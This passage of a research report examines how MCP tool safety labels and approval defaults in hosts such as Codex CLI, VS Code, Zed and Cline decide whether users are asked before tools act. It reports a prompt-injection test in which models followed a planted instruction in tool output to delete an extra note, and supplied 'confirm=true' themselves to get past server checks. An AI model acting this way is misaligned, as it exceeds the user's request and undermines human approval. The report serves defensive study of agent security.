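### The "safe" SQL tool

One real tool in the study has a reassuring description that hides its ability to write data. Its function, `query_data`, is described as "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database," so a user could reasonably expect it to look up salaries and reject anything else.

The code runs any SQL it receives without checking it, then calls `conn.commit()`, which makes any changes permanent. A request to list salaries would work, but so would a request to double one, if the database account had write permission. Shi, Zhang and colleagues classify this as both an overclaimed function and an undeclared change of state.

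The word "safely" is the main problem, because it suggests a check that does not exist. If the developer had written "executes any SQL statement", the description would have matched the code. The tool would still have been dangerous to auto-approve, but a reader would have known why.

Another tool in the study was described as requiring explicit user approval before it submitted an order to a financial exchange, but its code submitted the order directly. If a host relied on the server to request approval, the user would have seen no prompt.

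### A comparison of whole servers

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had earlier examined 10,240 servers with a program called MCPDiFF. The program traces calls between functions, then uses a language model to summarise what the code does and what the documentation claims. It converts both sets of summaries into numerical vectors to measure how much of the code's functionality has a match in the documentation.

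More than half of the servers (5,303) matched fully, another 3,544 matched by at least 80%, and the remaining 1,393 (13.6%) fell below that level. The 13.6% measures something different from DCIChecker's 11.2%, because MCPDiFF scores a whole server against files such as its README, while DCIChecker tests each tool against the description the model sees. By DCIChecker's count, 35% of servers had at least one inconsistent tool.

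A score for a whole server can also hide a single undocumented function that writes data. If a server has 20 documented functions and one undocumented function that deletes records, about 95% of its functions match, and MCPDiFF puts it in the "mostly match" group. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers contain a hidden write.

The individual cases are more useful for judging read-only claims. The documentation for the server `zerops-mcp` described a read-only GitHub integration, but Li and colleagues found an undocumented function, `updateUser`, that modifies user information.

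More popular servers did not reliably have more accurate documentation. Severe mismatches affected 3.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars and none of the 19 servers with at least 10,000. But full matches became rarer as popularity rose, falling from 53.5% of servers in the least popular group to four of those 19. Larger projects may have more functions to document.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues also tested DCIChecker against their own reconstruction of MCPDiFF. Of 197 real inconsistent tools, DCIChecker caught 192 and the reconstruction caught 90. This test favoured DCIChecker because the researchers had drawn 192 of the 197 tools from those it had already flagged. A fairer comparison used 280 inconsistent examples that the researchers had built with a language model's help. DCIChecker caught 263 of them and the reconstruction caught 112. Of the 40 examples with undeclared changes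 of state, DCIChecker caught 39 and the reconstruction caught 26.

### Why these results do not measure the hint's accuracy

DCIChecker and MCPDiFF test a tool's written description, which can be accurate when the label is wrong, or wrong when the label is accurate. Suppose a developer describes `delete_draft` as "permanently deletes a draft invoice" but sets `readOnlyHint` to `true`. DCIChecker would pass the tool because the description matches the code, but a host that trusted the label could run the deletion without asking the user. A vague description such as "process invoices" could fail the test even if the developer had correctly labelled the tool as a write.

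Other research on MCP descriptions does not show how closely the hints match the code. For example, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports incorrect parameter meanings in 3,449 of 10,831 servers, but this finding also concerns the prose descriptions rather than the hints. Trofimov and Novikov recorded the hints but did not examine the code, and they note that measuring the difference between the two would require analyzing implementations.

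A direct test would take tools whose developers set `readOnlyHint` to `true` and look for writes in their code. The 2.8% figure doesn't measure the error rate for these tools, because it covers every kind of tool. Developers who label their tools may be more careful than average, which would make the rate lower than 2.8%, but templates could make it higher.

The researchers would also have to decide whether a log entry counts as a change, which MCP leaves open. Remote servers are harder to check because their code is often private. A researcher could instead call each tool on a test account and compare the records before and after, but this would miss writes that happen only under certain conditions.

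### Checks before publication

Without such a study, the companies that run tool directories provide the main outside check on labels. For Claude's directory, Anthropic requires every tool to have a title and either `readOnlyHint: true`, if it only reads, or `destructiveHint: true`, if it modifies or deletes data. Tools marked read-only can run without the user confirming each call, while tools marked destructive always prompt the user.

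Anthropic also rejects tools that mix reads and writes. A server cannot offer a general `api_request` tool that accepts both GET and DELETE, even if its description explains which requests are safe. The developer has to split it into a read-only tool and at least one write tool, so that each can have an accurate label.

The submission process mainly checks that labels exist. According to Anthropic, the developer connects the server to an online portal, which retrieves the tools, groups them as read-only or write based on their annotations, and flags missing titles and annotations. The developer then confirms that they have run every tool. In an earlier FAQ, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing annotations.

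Anthropic automatically scans each submitted server for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. Some connectors later receive a "Verified" review, in which reviewers functionally test each tool. Anthropic says tools run the same way under either status. A read-only label on a Community connector can therefore help a tool run without confirmation even if no reviewer has tried it.

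A functional test can also miss a false label. If a reviewer calls `search_invoices` and gets the right invoices, the tool appears to work, even if the call also changed a "last viewed" field in the accounting system. The reviewer would notice the change only by looking for it there. Anthropic's rules require the description to match the tool's behaviour, but its published account of the review doesn't mention inspecting source code.

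OpenAI has similar rules for ChatGPT's directory. It tells developers to use `readOnlyHint` if a tool only retrieves or lists data and changes nothing outside the conversation. This is clearer than MCP's wording, which refers to the tool's environment. OpenAI also requires explicit labels for tools that create, update, delete, post or send, and for tools that interact with external systems or publish content.

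OpenAI asks for more detail than Anthropic. OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that developers must explain their annotations before they can submit. In a forum post, *MCP submission blocked*, a developer quotes an error message that requires `readOnlyHint`, `openWorldHint` and `destructiveHint` to be true or false on every tool, so developers cannot rely on MCP's defaults. Even a read-only tool needs a value for `destructiveHint`, so some of the redundant labels in Trofimov and Novikov's count may come from developers who were preparing for OpenAI's directory.

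OpenAI lists both missing and incorrect labels as a common cause of rejection. Another developer's post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes a rejection because annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior", which suggests that the review does more than check for empty fields. The message does not explain how the reviewer judged the behaviour. A reviewer who relied on the tool's name and description would catch an obvious mistake, such as a deletion tool labelled read-only, but not a hidden write.

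A dishonest developer can write a false explanation as easily as a false label, but the written explanations may still help honest developers catch mistakes. Someone who has to explain why `search_invoices` is read-only may remember that it updates the "last viewed" field.

### Changes after review

Even a thorough review covers only the server as it was at the time. A developer can later change a tool's code, change its label or add new tools, and a directory is more likely to detect some of these changes than others.

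A change to the code alone is the hardest to detect. A connector listing points to a remote server, and the developer can replace that server's code at any time. If the developer adds a write operation to `search_invoices` but keeps its name, description and label, the tool list stays the same. Anthropic requires developers to keep their descriptions accurate, but a developer's promise to do so does not prevent the change.

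Changes to the tool list are visible but may not lead to another review. Manufact, a company that sells pre-submission checks for MCP servers, writes that Claude's directory automatically picks up new tools and small changes to tool names, descriptions or arguments. By Manufact's account, a developer could add a tool to an approved server without resubmitting the server. A formal resubmission goes through automated review again. In ChatGPT's directory, if a developer moves an app back to draft and resubmits it, the app becomes a new item for review.

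Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that the registry descriptions of only 8.6% changed. This could mean that the servers were stable, or that developers updated the code and left the text alone. The figure covers registry descriptions, so it does not show how often developers change a tool's label.

Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes the stronger check of examining a server's source code to confirm that a tool labelled read-only does not write to any external state. Stacklok's registry already verifies who signed a server's software and whether the software came from the expected source code, and the company calls examining that code a "natural next step". Shi, Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend that registries require evidence that descriptions match the code, especially for tools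 that could do serious harm.

This approach works best for software that users install themselves. A company could review one version of the accounting server, approve its labels and block other versions until someone reviews them. For a remote server, the company would also need evidence that the operator is still running the reviewed code. In either case, the code may call another service whose code the reviewer cannot see.

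## What host applications do with the label

A false read-only label matters only if the host acts on it. MCP recommends human approval for calls but does not require it. According to *When Neither Side Confirms*, most of the popular open-source hosts run every call without approval by default, whatever its label.

### Defaults in 41 hosts

The study covers 25 applications, such as coding agents, chat programs and workflow platforms, and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. For each host, an AI coding agent read the source code to trace what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation or, for an SDK, in its shortest documented example. A second agent, from another vendor, independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

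| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Hosts | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No approval step | 32 | Cline, LibreChat, n8n, all 16 SDKs |
| Host asks the user | 7 | VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed |
| Host decides from the annotations | 1 | Codex CLI |
| A language-model classifier decides | 1 | Qwen Code |

Sixteen of the 25 applications have no approval step, though three of them make narrower checks. LobeHub prompts the user about blacklisted shell commands and paths to credential files, Cherry Studio about certain tools on its bundled file server, and Kilo Code about calls in its plan and ask modes. In their default modes, none of the three would prompt the user before running `delete_draft` on an accounting server the bookkeeper had added.

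In *Tool Annotations*, the sales-software company Outreach tells users of its MCP server that most MCP clients auto-approve tools marked read-only. Most of the 41 hosts do run such tools without asking, but the researchers found only two, Codex CLI and VS Code, that do so because of the label. The 32 hosts without an approval step would also run a deletion without asking.

An earlier and larger survey had similar results. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) collected 1,723 client applications from GitHub and used a language model to classify each one from its most relevant files. They found a step that blocks a call until the user approves it in 638 of the 1,714 applications they could classify (37.2%). In a manual check of 30 random applications, 96.5% of the model's classifications were correct.

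Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, while the study of 41 hosts examined default behavior. Their findings differ on the chat application 5ire. Majeed and colleagues describe it as prompting the user before each call to allow the tool always, once or never, but the later study found no approval step in its default setup. The two teams may have read different versions, or 5ire may have an approval step that is off by default.

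More of the applications in the larger survey, 77.2%, let users switch servers or tools on and off. A bookkeeper can switch off `delete_draft` to prevent the agent from calling it, but the agent can still call the remaining tools without asking unless the application also has an approval step. One in five applications had neither an on/off switch nor an approval step.

### Codex CLI's rule

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, is the only host of the 41 whose default depends mainly on annotations. According to *When Neither Side Confirms*, it asks the user before an MCP call unless the tool meets one of two conditions:

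- Its annotations mark it as read-only and not destructive.
- Its annotations mark it as non-destructive and closed-world.

The rule gives these results for the accounting server's tools:

| Tool | Annotations | Does Codex CLI ask? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `search_invoices` | Read-only, not destructive | No |
| `add_note` | Write, non-destructive, closed-world | No |
| `send_reminder` | Write, non-destructive, open-world | Yes |
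| `delete_draft` | Write, destructive | Yes |
| Any tool | None | Yes |

Codex CLI therefore runs `add_note` without asking for approval, even though the tool changes an invoice and its developer labelled it correctly. The second condition exempts small local writes, so this default does not separate reads from writes.

A tool can also carry contradictory labels. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that a tool annotated as destructive always requires approval, even if it also has a read-only hint. Codex previously required no approval for a tool marked both read-only and destructive. The code change *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* replaced a test of that behavior.

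Both the old test and its replacement checked for hints that a developer had set explicitly. On its own, neither would have triggered an approval prompt for a tool with no hints, despite MCP's cautious defaults. The later source trace showed that Codex CLI now asks for approval of unlabelled tools, but a third-party table in *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) shows them running without approval in Codex's `auto` mode.

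The same article describes an optional mode called `writes`, which OpenAI added in July 2026. In this mode Codex runs tools marked read-only and asks about everything else, so it would ask before running `add_note`. The mode also stops users from approving a tool for the rest of a session. Vaughan explains in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that without this mode, Codex can remember an approval by server, connector and tool name. The remembered approval does not include the arguments, so approving the deletion of one draft could also approve the deletion of the next.

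Other parts of Codex rely on the same labels. An administrator can set `destructive_enabled = false` for a connected app, which blocks any tool whose annotations mark it as destructive but not a destructive tool that lacks the annotation. Users can also have a second AI agent review approval requests in their place, but OpenAI says this agent reviews only actions that already need approval, so it would never review a call to a tool falsely labeled read-only.

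The label can also affect when tools run. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*, reports that Codex runs tools marked read-only in parallel and other tools one at a time. If a tool that writes to a file is wrongly marked read-only, two simultaneous calls could interfere with each other.

### VS Code's exemption

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asks for approval before an MCP tool call unless the tool is marked read-only or its server runs in a sandbox. On an unsandboxed server, it asks before calling an unlabelled tool, and also before calling `add_note`, because it has no exemption for writes that look harmless.

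A call can skip the prompt either because the tool is self-declared as read-only or because its server runs in a sandbox, which enforces limits from outside the server. A sandboxed server may still be able to write wherever its settings allow, so a call that runs without a prompt is not necessarily read-only.

VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents* also distinguishes enabling a tool from approving its use. The agent can request any enabled tool, but the call goes ahead only if it passes the permission checks.

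### A report tool with a false label

Suppose the accounting server has a tool called `get_report`, which the developer has marked read-only and non-destructive. The tool returns a summary of unpaid invoices, but it also saves the summary as `unpaid.xlsx` in a shared folder, replacing any file of that name. The bookkeeper has spent the morning adding comments to last week's copy. She asks the agent for an up-to-date summary, and the model calls `get_report`.

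In Codex CLI, the tool meets the first condition for running without approval. Codex forwards the call, the server overwrites the spreadsheet, and the bookkeeper receives a correct summary with no sign that her comments are gone. The stricter `writes` mode would not prevent this, because it accepts the same label. Codex would have asked for her approval first if the label had been accurate or missing.

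VS Code also runs the call, because it exempts tools marked read-only from its confirmation prompt. If the server ran in a sandbox, VS Code would skip the prompt whatever the label, and the file would survive only if the sandbox stopped the server from writing to the shared folder.

By default, the code editor Zed asks the user before an MCP call, whatever the tool's label. The prompt may not protect the bookkeeper's file, though. If it shows a tool called `get_report` and a date range, she has little reason to refuse. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol project wrote that no MCP client showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts. Even if Zed showed them, she would see a false label that made the call look safe.

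Cline, a coding agent that runs in code editors, has no approval step for MCP calls by default. It runs `get_report` whether the developer has labelled the tool accurately, falsely or not at all.

| Host | False read-only label | Accurate destructive label | No label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex CLI | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| VS Code, server not sandboxed | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Zed | Asks | Asks | Asks |
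| Cline | Runs | Runs | Runs |

The false label changes the outcome only in Codex CLI and VS Code, so their users depend on developers to label tools correctly. Zed's users depend on their own attention instead. This does not make Codex CLI and VS Code riskier than Cline, which does not prompt the bookkeeper whatever the label.

Giving that attention becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding extension complains that every call to a frequently used logging tool produces a prompt, which makes unattended work impossible. The user had tried an "always allow" setting that works in other extensions, but it had no effect in Antigravity.

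A developer can also falsely mark a tool as non-destructive. If the developer admits that `get_report` writes but marks it non-destructive and closed-world, Codex CLI still runs it by default without prompting the user. VS Code does prompt the user, because the tool is no longer marked read-only.

### Questions from the server

A server can add a second check through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets it send the user a question through the host. For example, `delete_draft` could pause until the bookkeeper confirms the invoice number. This works only if the host supports elicitation and shows the question. If it does not, the server must either continue or refuse, and MCP's specification does not prescribe which.

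*When Neither Side Confirms* studied 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). It counted a tool as destructive if a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

Another 8.9% have a check that the model can pass without a person, typically by setting an argument such as `confirm=true`. In one set of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set this argument on its first call in 135 of 160 cases, before the server had asked for it. Such an argument may catch a model's mistake, but it does not show that the user agreed.

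Even tools that use elicitation can often run without an answer from the user. The researchers found 168 destructive tools, in 19 repositories, that ask the user by default. If the host cannot relay the question, 30 of them run anyway, 100 accept a flag or token that the model can supply, and 38 refuse to run.

One server in the registry has a tool that drops an entire database. The tool asks the user first, but skips the question when the host does not support elicitation. Cline and LibreChat do not support elicitation and, by default, do not ask before MCP calls, so in either host the tool can drop the database without asking the user.

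Some server developers leave out a confirmation step because they expect the host application to provide one. A server that controls QGIS, a mapping program, skips confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its instructions. But 32 hosts have no approval step, and only six of those show a server's questions by default.

Elicitation offers little protection against an incorrect read-only label. A developer who believes that `get_report` only reads has no reason to add a prompt for the user, and a dishonest developer would leave it out. Elicitation is more useful when the developer knows that a tool is dangerous.

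### Pairing destructive tools with hosts

Whether a person sees a destructive call depends on both the host and the server. The researchers therefore paired each of 269 destructive tools from their sample with every host, weighting the tools to represent the registry. Under default settings, no person has to approve the call in 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications and in 74.9% of the pairs with all 41 hosts.

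The host largely determines whether the user is asked for approval. In the pairs with applications, the host prompts the user in 31.9% of cases, while the server does so in only about 3%. The share with no approval is close to the share of applications that have no approval step (16 of 25, or 64%).

The researchers then calculated what would happen if all the hosts or all the servers changed their behaviour. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. Its last column covers tools that a rule-based program had flagged as possibly destructive but were not.

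| Behaviour | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Harmless flagged pairs in which the user is asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows the server's questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is annotated read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0% | 32.5% |

Supporting elicitation everywhere would change little, because so few tools use it. If every destructive tool refused to run without an answer from the user, none would run unapproved, but 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal. Some users would approve a call in the host and then have it rejected by the server, which cannot detect the earlier approval. The researchers suggest letting hosts notify servers that they obtain human approval, so that servers refuse only when nobody has been asked.

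Host applications would close most of the gap if they asked users before running any tool that lacks a label marking it as safe, which is close to following MCP's defaults. But users would then see a prompt for most of the harmless tools the program had flagged. The 82.6% figure excludes the many ordinary searches that never looked destructive, and the unlabeled ones would trigger prompts too.

The remaining 5.4% consists of pairs in which a destructive tool declares either `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: false` and the server does not confirm the call. Because it combines both hints, it is not an error rate for the read-only hint. It also counts safe labels among destructive tools, whereas host developers need to know how many tools labeled read-only actually write. A host that skipped prompts only for tools labeled read-only would still prompt for those falsely labeled only as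 non-destructive, but users would see more prompts overall.

The true remainder is probably larger, because the program that flagged the tools missed 83% of the destructive ones in the 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full. Adding the missed tools raises the remainder to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The program would probably miss `get_report` too, since its rules mainly search tool names for words such as "delete" and "send", and ignore those words when the name begins with "get" or "list".

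Language models labelled which tools were destructive, and the labels were somewhat too strict. Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the labels on 51 of the 56 they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the label was "destructive" but the people considered the action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

The percentages also depend on which hosts the researchers chose, mostly the projects with the most stars in each category. Each host counts equally, however many people use it, and each tool counts even if no one calls it. The 60.7% is therefore not an estimate of the share of destructive calls that run without approval in everyday use.

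Users can also change the defaults. Zed asks before running tools, but users can set its tool permissions to "allow" so that it stops asking. Some hosts allow the opposite change. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* shows how to make Codex ask before using any tool on a server except one search tool, which the user exempts by name. In this setup, the user's choice replaces the developer's label.

### Claude, Cursor and ChatGPT

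The 41 hosts are all open source, so the researchers could read their code. They used documentation to classify seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. Adding these seven to the 25 applications lowers the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%. The share would be about 47.4% if all seven asked for approval before every destructive call, so that appears to be how the documentation describes them.

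This calculation does not show how the seven treat `get_report`. Few of the sampled destructive tools are falsely labelled read-only, so exempting those few would barely change the total.

In *MCP plugin*, a feature request for the content-management system Payload, a developer reports that claude.ai separates read-only tools from those that change data and uses the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. Anthropic's directory rule lets tools marked read-only run without confirmation. If Claude also follows that rule, the false label would let `get_report` overwrite the bookkeeper's file.

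ChatGPT also sorts tools by their labels. In *My MCP Tools Were Showing as Write Tools in ChatGPT Dev Mode*, Taylor describes connecting a server whose tools only fetched articles from a website for programmers. ChatGPT's developer mode listed them all as write tools until Taylor added `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint`. This matches MCP's default for unlabelled tools and suggests that ChatGPT would list `get_report` as a read. Taylor's example shows how ChatGPT displays tools, but not when it asks for approval.

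### Approval in agent toolkits

All 16 SDKs in the study run MCP calls without approval unless a programmer changes something. Seven have a dedicated approval option that is off by default: Agno, Google ADK, Mastra, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK, Pydantic AI and Vercel AI SDK. Five others provide a hook that lets the programmer run code before each call. The remaining four offer neither.

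SDK makers leave approval to whoever builds the application because an SDK may run inside a web service or an overnight job, where it has no window for showing a prompt. A company that builds its own invoice agent with one of these SDKs has to add the check itself. If it follows only the shortest example in the documentation, the agent can call `delete_draft` without approval, just as it can call `search_invoices`.

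The researchers tested the consequences with a small server that stored notes in memory. They asked an agent to list the notes and delete a particular one. The listing tool was genuinely read-only, but its output contained a planted instruction to delete a second note. They ran the test with five low-cost models through four SDKs with default approval settings.

Four of the five models followed the instruction and deleted the second note, in 479 of their 960 runs. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did in 240 runs. Results varied far more between models than between SDKs. Deletions by the four models ranged from 10 to 215 out of 240 runs each, while the totals for the four SDKs ranged only from 105 to 126. These were inexpensive models, so the figures do not show how often more capable ones would follow the same text.

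Some versions of the server refused to delete a note unless the call included `confirm=true`. When the planted text did not mention this argument, the models still added it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts. The server's refusal message and the tool's description both named the argument, so a model could easily find it.

An accurate read-only label on the listing tool would not have prevented any of these deletions. Under Codex CLI's rule, the listing would have run automatically and each deletion would have needed approval. But the user had asked for one deletion and would have had to notice that the second approval prompt was for a different note.

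## Risk flags in other agent platforms

Outside MCP, OpenAI's GPT Actions, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Amazon Bedrock Agents each have a setting that developers use to mark which calls need a person's consent. A proposal named WebMCP would bring MCP's read-only hint to web pages. The platforms differ in who fills in the setting and in what happens when nobody does.

### OpenAI's consequential flag

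A GPT is a customised version of ChatGPT, and an action connects it to an outside web service. The GPT's builder describes the service in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists a service's addresses, the HTTP methods each one accepts and the inputs it needs. Each pairing of an address with a method is an operation, and the builder can add a field named `x-openai-isConsequential` to any operation. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example of a consequential action.

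| Flag | What ChatGPT does | "Always allow" button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `true` | Asks the user before every call | Hidden |
| `false` | Lets the user turn off further questions | Shown |
| Absent, GET operation | Same as `false` | Shown |
| Absent, any other method | Same as `true` | Hidden |

According to this documentation, when the flag is `false`, ChatGPT shows the user a button, and calls run without confirmation only after the user clicks it. Even a harmless lookup can disclose information, because ChatGPT may send parts of the conversation to the service.

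OpenAI still documents both actions and the flag. Administrators of a company workspace can also restrict actions to approved domains. That setting limits which services a GPT can reach, regardless of the flags its builder chose, but it does not separate reads from writes within an approved service.

### Guessing risk from the HTTP method

OpenAI's rule for operations without a flag relies on the HTTP convention that GET requests only retrieve information. The rule saves builders from labelling every operation, but it gives the wrong result when a service doesn't follow the convention.

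Suppose the bookkeeper's firm builds a GPT for its accounting system, which accepts searches at `POST /invoices/search`, and leaves out the flag. When the bookkeeper requests last month's unpaid invoices, ChatGPT treats the search as consequential and requires her confirmation before running it. Searching a different month requires confirmation again, and she has no "always allow" button. The builder can fix this by setting the flag to `false`.

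The same system has an old address, `GET /invoices/1042/remind`, that emails a payment reminder to a customer. Without a flag, ChatGPT treats this operation as inconsequential and offers the button. If the bookkeeper clicks it, ChatGPT can call the address again without asking, and each call sends the customer another email. To prevent this, the builder has to notice that the operation does more than retrieve information, and then set its flag to `true`.

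The method rule will also misclassify requests to some newer services. OpenAI's wording treats every method except GET as consequential, which would include a search sent with QUERY, the safe method added to HTTP in June 2026.

Builders can set the flag in bulk. A blog post, *Add OpenAI flags to OpenAPI descriptions*, shows how to do this with an overlay, a small file of edits to an existing OpenAPI description. Its example sets the flag to `true` on every POST operation. ChatGPT would assume that value anyway, so the invoice search would still trigger a prompt each time. A builder who knows the service could instead write an overlay that sets the flag to `false` on the searches only.

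### Microsoft 365 Copilot's prompts

A plugin for Microsoft 365 Copilot connects it to an MCP server or an ordinary web API. Copilot asks the user to allow the connection the first time it uses the plugin. Microsoft says that GET operations run without confirmation after that. For other HTTP methods, Copilot shows the user the data it is about to send and asks them to allow or decline.

This makes a badly designed GET address more dangerous than in ChatGPT. If the bookkeeper allows the accounting plugin so that Copilot can search invoices, Copilot can later call `GET /invoices/1042/remind` without asking. In ChatGPT, she would first have to click "always allow".

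The HTTP method can't distinguish reads from writes on MCP servers, because MCP's web transport sends every tool call, including searches, as a POST request. Copilot instead relies on the `readOnlyHint` label. If the server's developer sets it to `true`, Copilot stops prompting the user about that tool after the first connection. A false label can therefore remove a prompt in Copilot, as it can in Codex CLI and VS Code.

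Microsoft previously used OpenAI's flag for web APIs. In an early version of its documentation, Microsoft told developers that the flag controlled Copilot's "always allow" option and advised them to set the flag to `true` for any action with side effects in the external system. In a later version, Microsoft gave the example of `GET /reminders`, which Copilot would run without asking after the first connection unless the developer set the flag to `true`. Microsoft no longer mentions the flag on its page about confirmation prompts. It still tells API developers there that they can change the prompts for individual operations, but its only example uses MCP's hint.

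Copilot also reads a manifest, a file in which the developer describes the plugin. The manifest has its own property, `isNonConsequential`, in its confirmation settings. In version 2.4, Microsoft changed how this property works for GET operations described in OpenAPI.

Developers can also write the question that Copilot shows. In Microsoft's example, the question for a budget search is "Do you want to allow searching for budgets?" If the developer supplies no text, Copilot uses the function's description. A dishonest developer could write a reassuring question for a deletion, much as a malicious MCP server could choose a misleading title. For operations other than GET, the user can compare the question with the data that Copilot displays, but may not be able to tell from an invoice number alone that the call deletes the invoice.

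### Microsoft's data-handling categories

The manifest can also describe what a function does with data. Microsoft added this "data handling attestation" in version 2.2, in November 2024. An attestation is a statement that the developer vouches for. It has five categories, which might apply to accounting tools as follows:

| Category | Possible example |
| --- | --- |
| Public data | Looking up an exchange rate |
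| Private data | Searching the firm's invoices |
| Transformation | Converting invoice totals to another currency |
| Export | Sending the invoices to an outside auditor |
| State change | Deleting a draft invoice |

The categories distinguish operations that a read-only flag groups together. An exchange-rate lookup and an invoice search both leave their systems unchanged, but only the invoice search exposes confidential records to the model. An export may also leave the firm's records unchanged while sending copies of them elsewhere.

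The rules on Microsoft's page about confirmation prompts depend on the HTTP method, the read-only hint and whether the user has already allowed the plugin. They don't assign a different prompt to each category, so a developer can't use them to request, for example, a prompt for exports but not for transformations. They also don't cover a tool that its developer declares as a state change in the manifest but labels read-only on the MCP server.

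### Confirmation in Amazon Bedrock Agents

Companies use Amazon Bedrock Agents to build their own agents. Its confirmation setting lets developers choose, for each action, whether a user has to agree before the action runs. The setting does not describe a tool's effects. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* still documents it, including for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud.

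If the accounting firm turned on confirmation for `send_reminder`, a call would go through these steps:

1. The model selects `send_reminder` and fills in the invoice number.
2. Bedrock returns the function's name, its inputs and an identifier for the call to the firm's application.
3. The application shows the bookkeeper the proposed action and lets her confirm or deny it.
4. The application sends her answer back in a field named `confirmationState`. The reminder goes out only if the answer is `CONFIRM`.

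AWS recommends the setting as a defence against prompt injection. With confirmation on, planted text can still lead the model to propose a reminder, but the bookkeeper can refuse it. She can do so only if the firm's application asks her, because the application sends the answer to Bedrock.

AWS's technical reference lists `requireConfirmation` as an optional field that accepts `ENABLED` or `DISABLED`. A developer who tried the feature soon after its release reported that it was off by default (*Bedrock Agentsでユーザー確認機能が追加されたので試してみた*, 2024). If the firm's developer forgets to turn it on for `send_reminder`, the agent can send reminders without asking for confirmation.

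A fixed setting also treats every call to an action alike. According to the documentation for ADK, Google's agent toolkit, developers can instead write a function that determines from a call's inputs whether it needs approval. A reimbursement tool could then require approval only for amounts above a limit.

### WebMCP's hints for web pages

WebMCP would let a website offer its own functions as tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. A shop could register one tool that searches its catalogue and another that places an order, so the agent wouldn't have to work out which buttons to click. In the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, `readOnlyHint: true` means that a tool "does not modify any state and only reads data". Taken literally, "any state" would exclude a search that adds an entry to a log, as MCP's definition would.

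The draft handles a missing hint more reliably than MCP. When a page registers a tool, the browser records the hint as false unless the page has set it to `true`, whereas an MCP host must apply that default itself. However, the browser's record does not distinguish between a developer who declared a tool to be a write operation and one who never considered whether it was.

The group soon discussed how further hints could mark actions that deserve more caution than an ordinary write, according to the minutes of its 14 May meeting, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). Johann Hofmann favoured a hint for reversible actions, because people like being able to undo things as they explore an interface. He pointed out that drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not. He was less sure about creating a calendar event that sends invitations. Victor Huang thought the invitation could be both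 consequential and destructive, but worried that developers might apply "consequential" too loosely.

Dominic Farolino suggested putting such warnings in the tool's description, where the model could weigh them against the user's intent. Hofmann objected that the hint was not meant for the model. A browser designed to rely less on the model's judgment could use a hint to withhold certain tools from it, and simpler agents could follow it too. Huang likewise wanted a value that software could filter on, either a yes-or-no field or a choice from a fixed list. The group decided to identify use cases before settling on a hint.

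By September, Chrome's guidance for website developers included two more hints. Google Chrome (2026) recommends `consequentialHint` for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so the agent or browser can ask the user first. It recommends `untrustedContentHint` for tools that return text from users or other outside sources. On a shopping site, a tool that fetches customer reviews could be read-only and still need `untrustedContentHint`, because anyone can write a review.

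Google Chrome advises agent developers to assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. The website supplies both the description and the hint, and the same guidance warns that malicious sites may hide instructions in tool descriptions. Under the agent-browser project's stricter rule for its browser tool, consequential operations remain subject to the host's confirmation policy, and a hint from a page cannot bypass it.

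A tool can be correctly labelled read-only and still be unsuitable for some callers. Google's example for Chrome is `getFavoriteProducts`, which changes nothing but reveals a person's preferences. By default, other websites cannot use a page's tools. A developer can allow particular sites to use them, and Google advises allowing only sites with which the developer would share the data directly.

WebMCP is still experimental. Google Chrome offers it as an origin trial, a limited public test, from Chrome 149. The website-auditing company Lumar cites a July 2026 survey that found almost no use outside demonstrations. In June, W3C recorded that the proposal was moving from a community group to a working group, which can put specifications on the path to becoming web standards. According to the minutes of a W3C meeting on 20 August, reviews of the proposal's architecture, privacy and security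 were still pending, and the group agreed to add another annotation to distinguish tools for debugging a website from tools for its users.

### Who writes the flag, and what a missing one means

| Platform | What the flag expresses | Who writes it | If it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Actions | Consequential or not | The GPT's builder | GET counts as inconsequential, other methods as consequential |
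| Microsoft 365 Copilot | For MCP tools, read-only or not, with separate data-handling categories | The MCP server's or plugin's developer | After the first connection, Copilot runs GET operations and asks about other methods |
| Bedrock Agents | Ask the user or not | The agent's developer | The action runs without asking |
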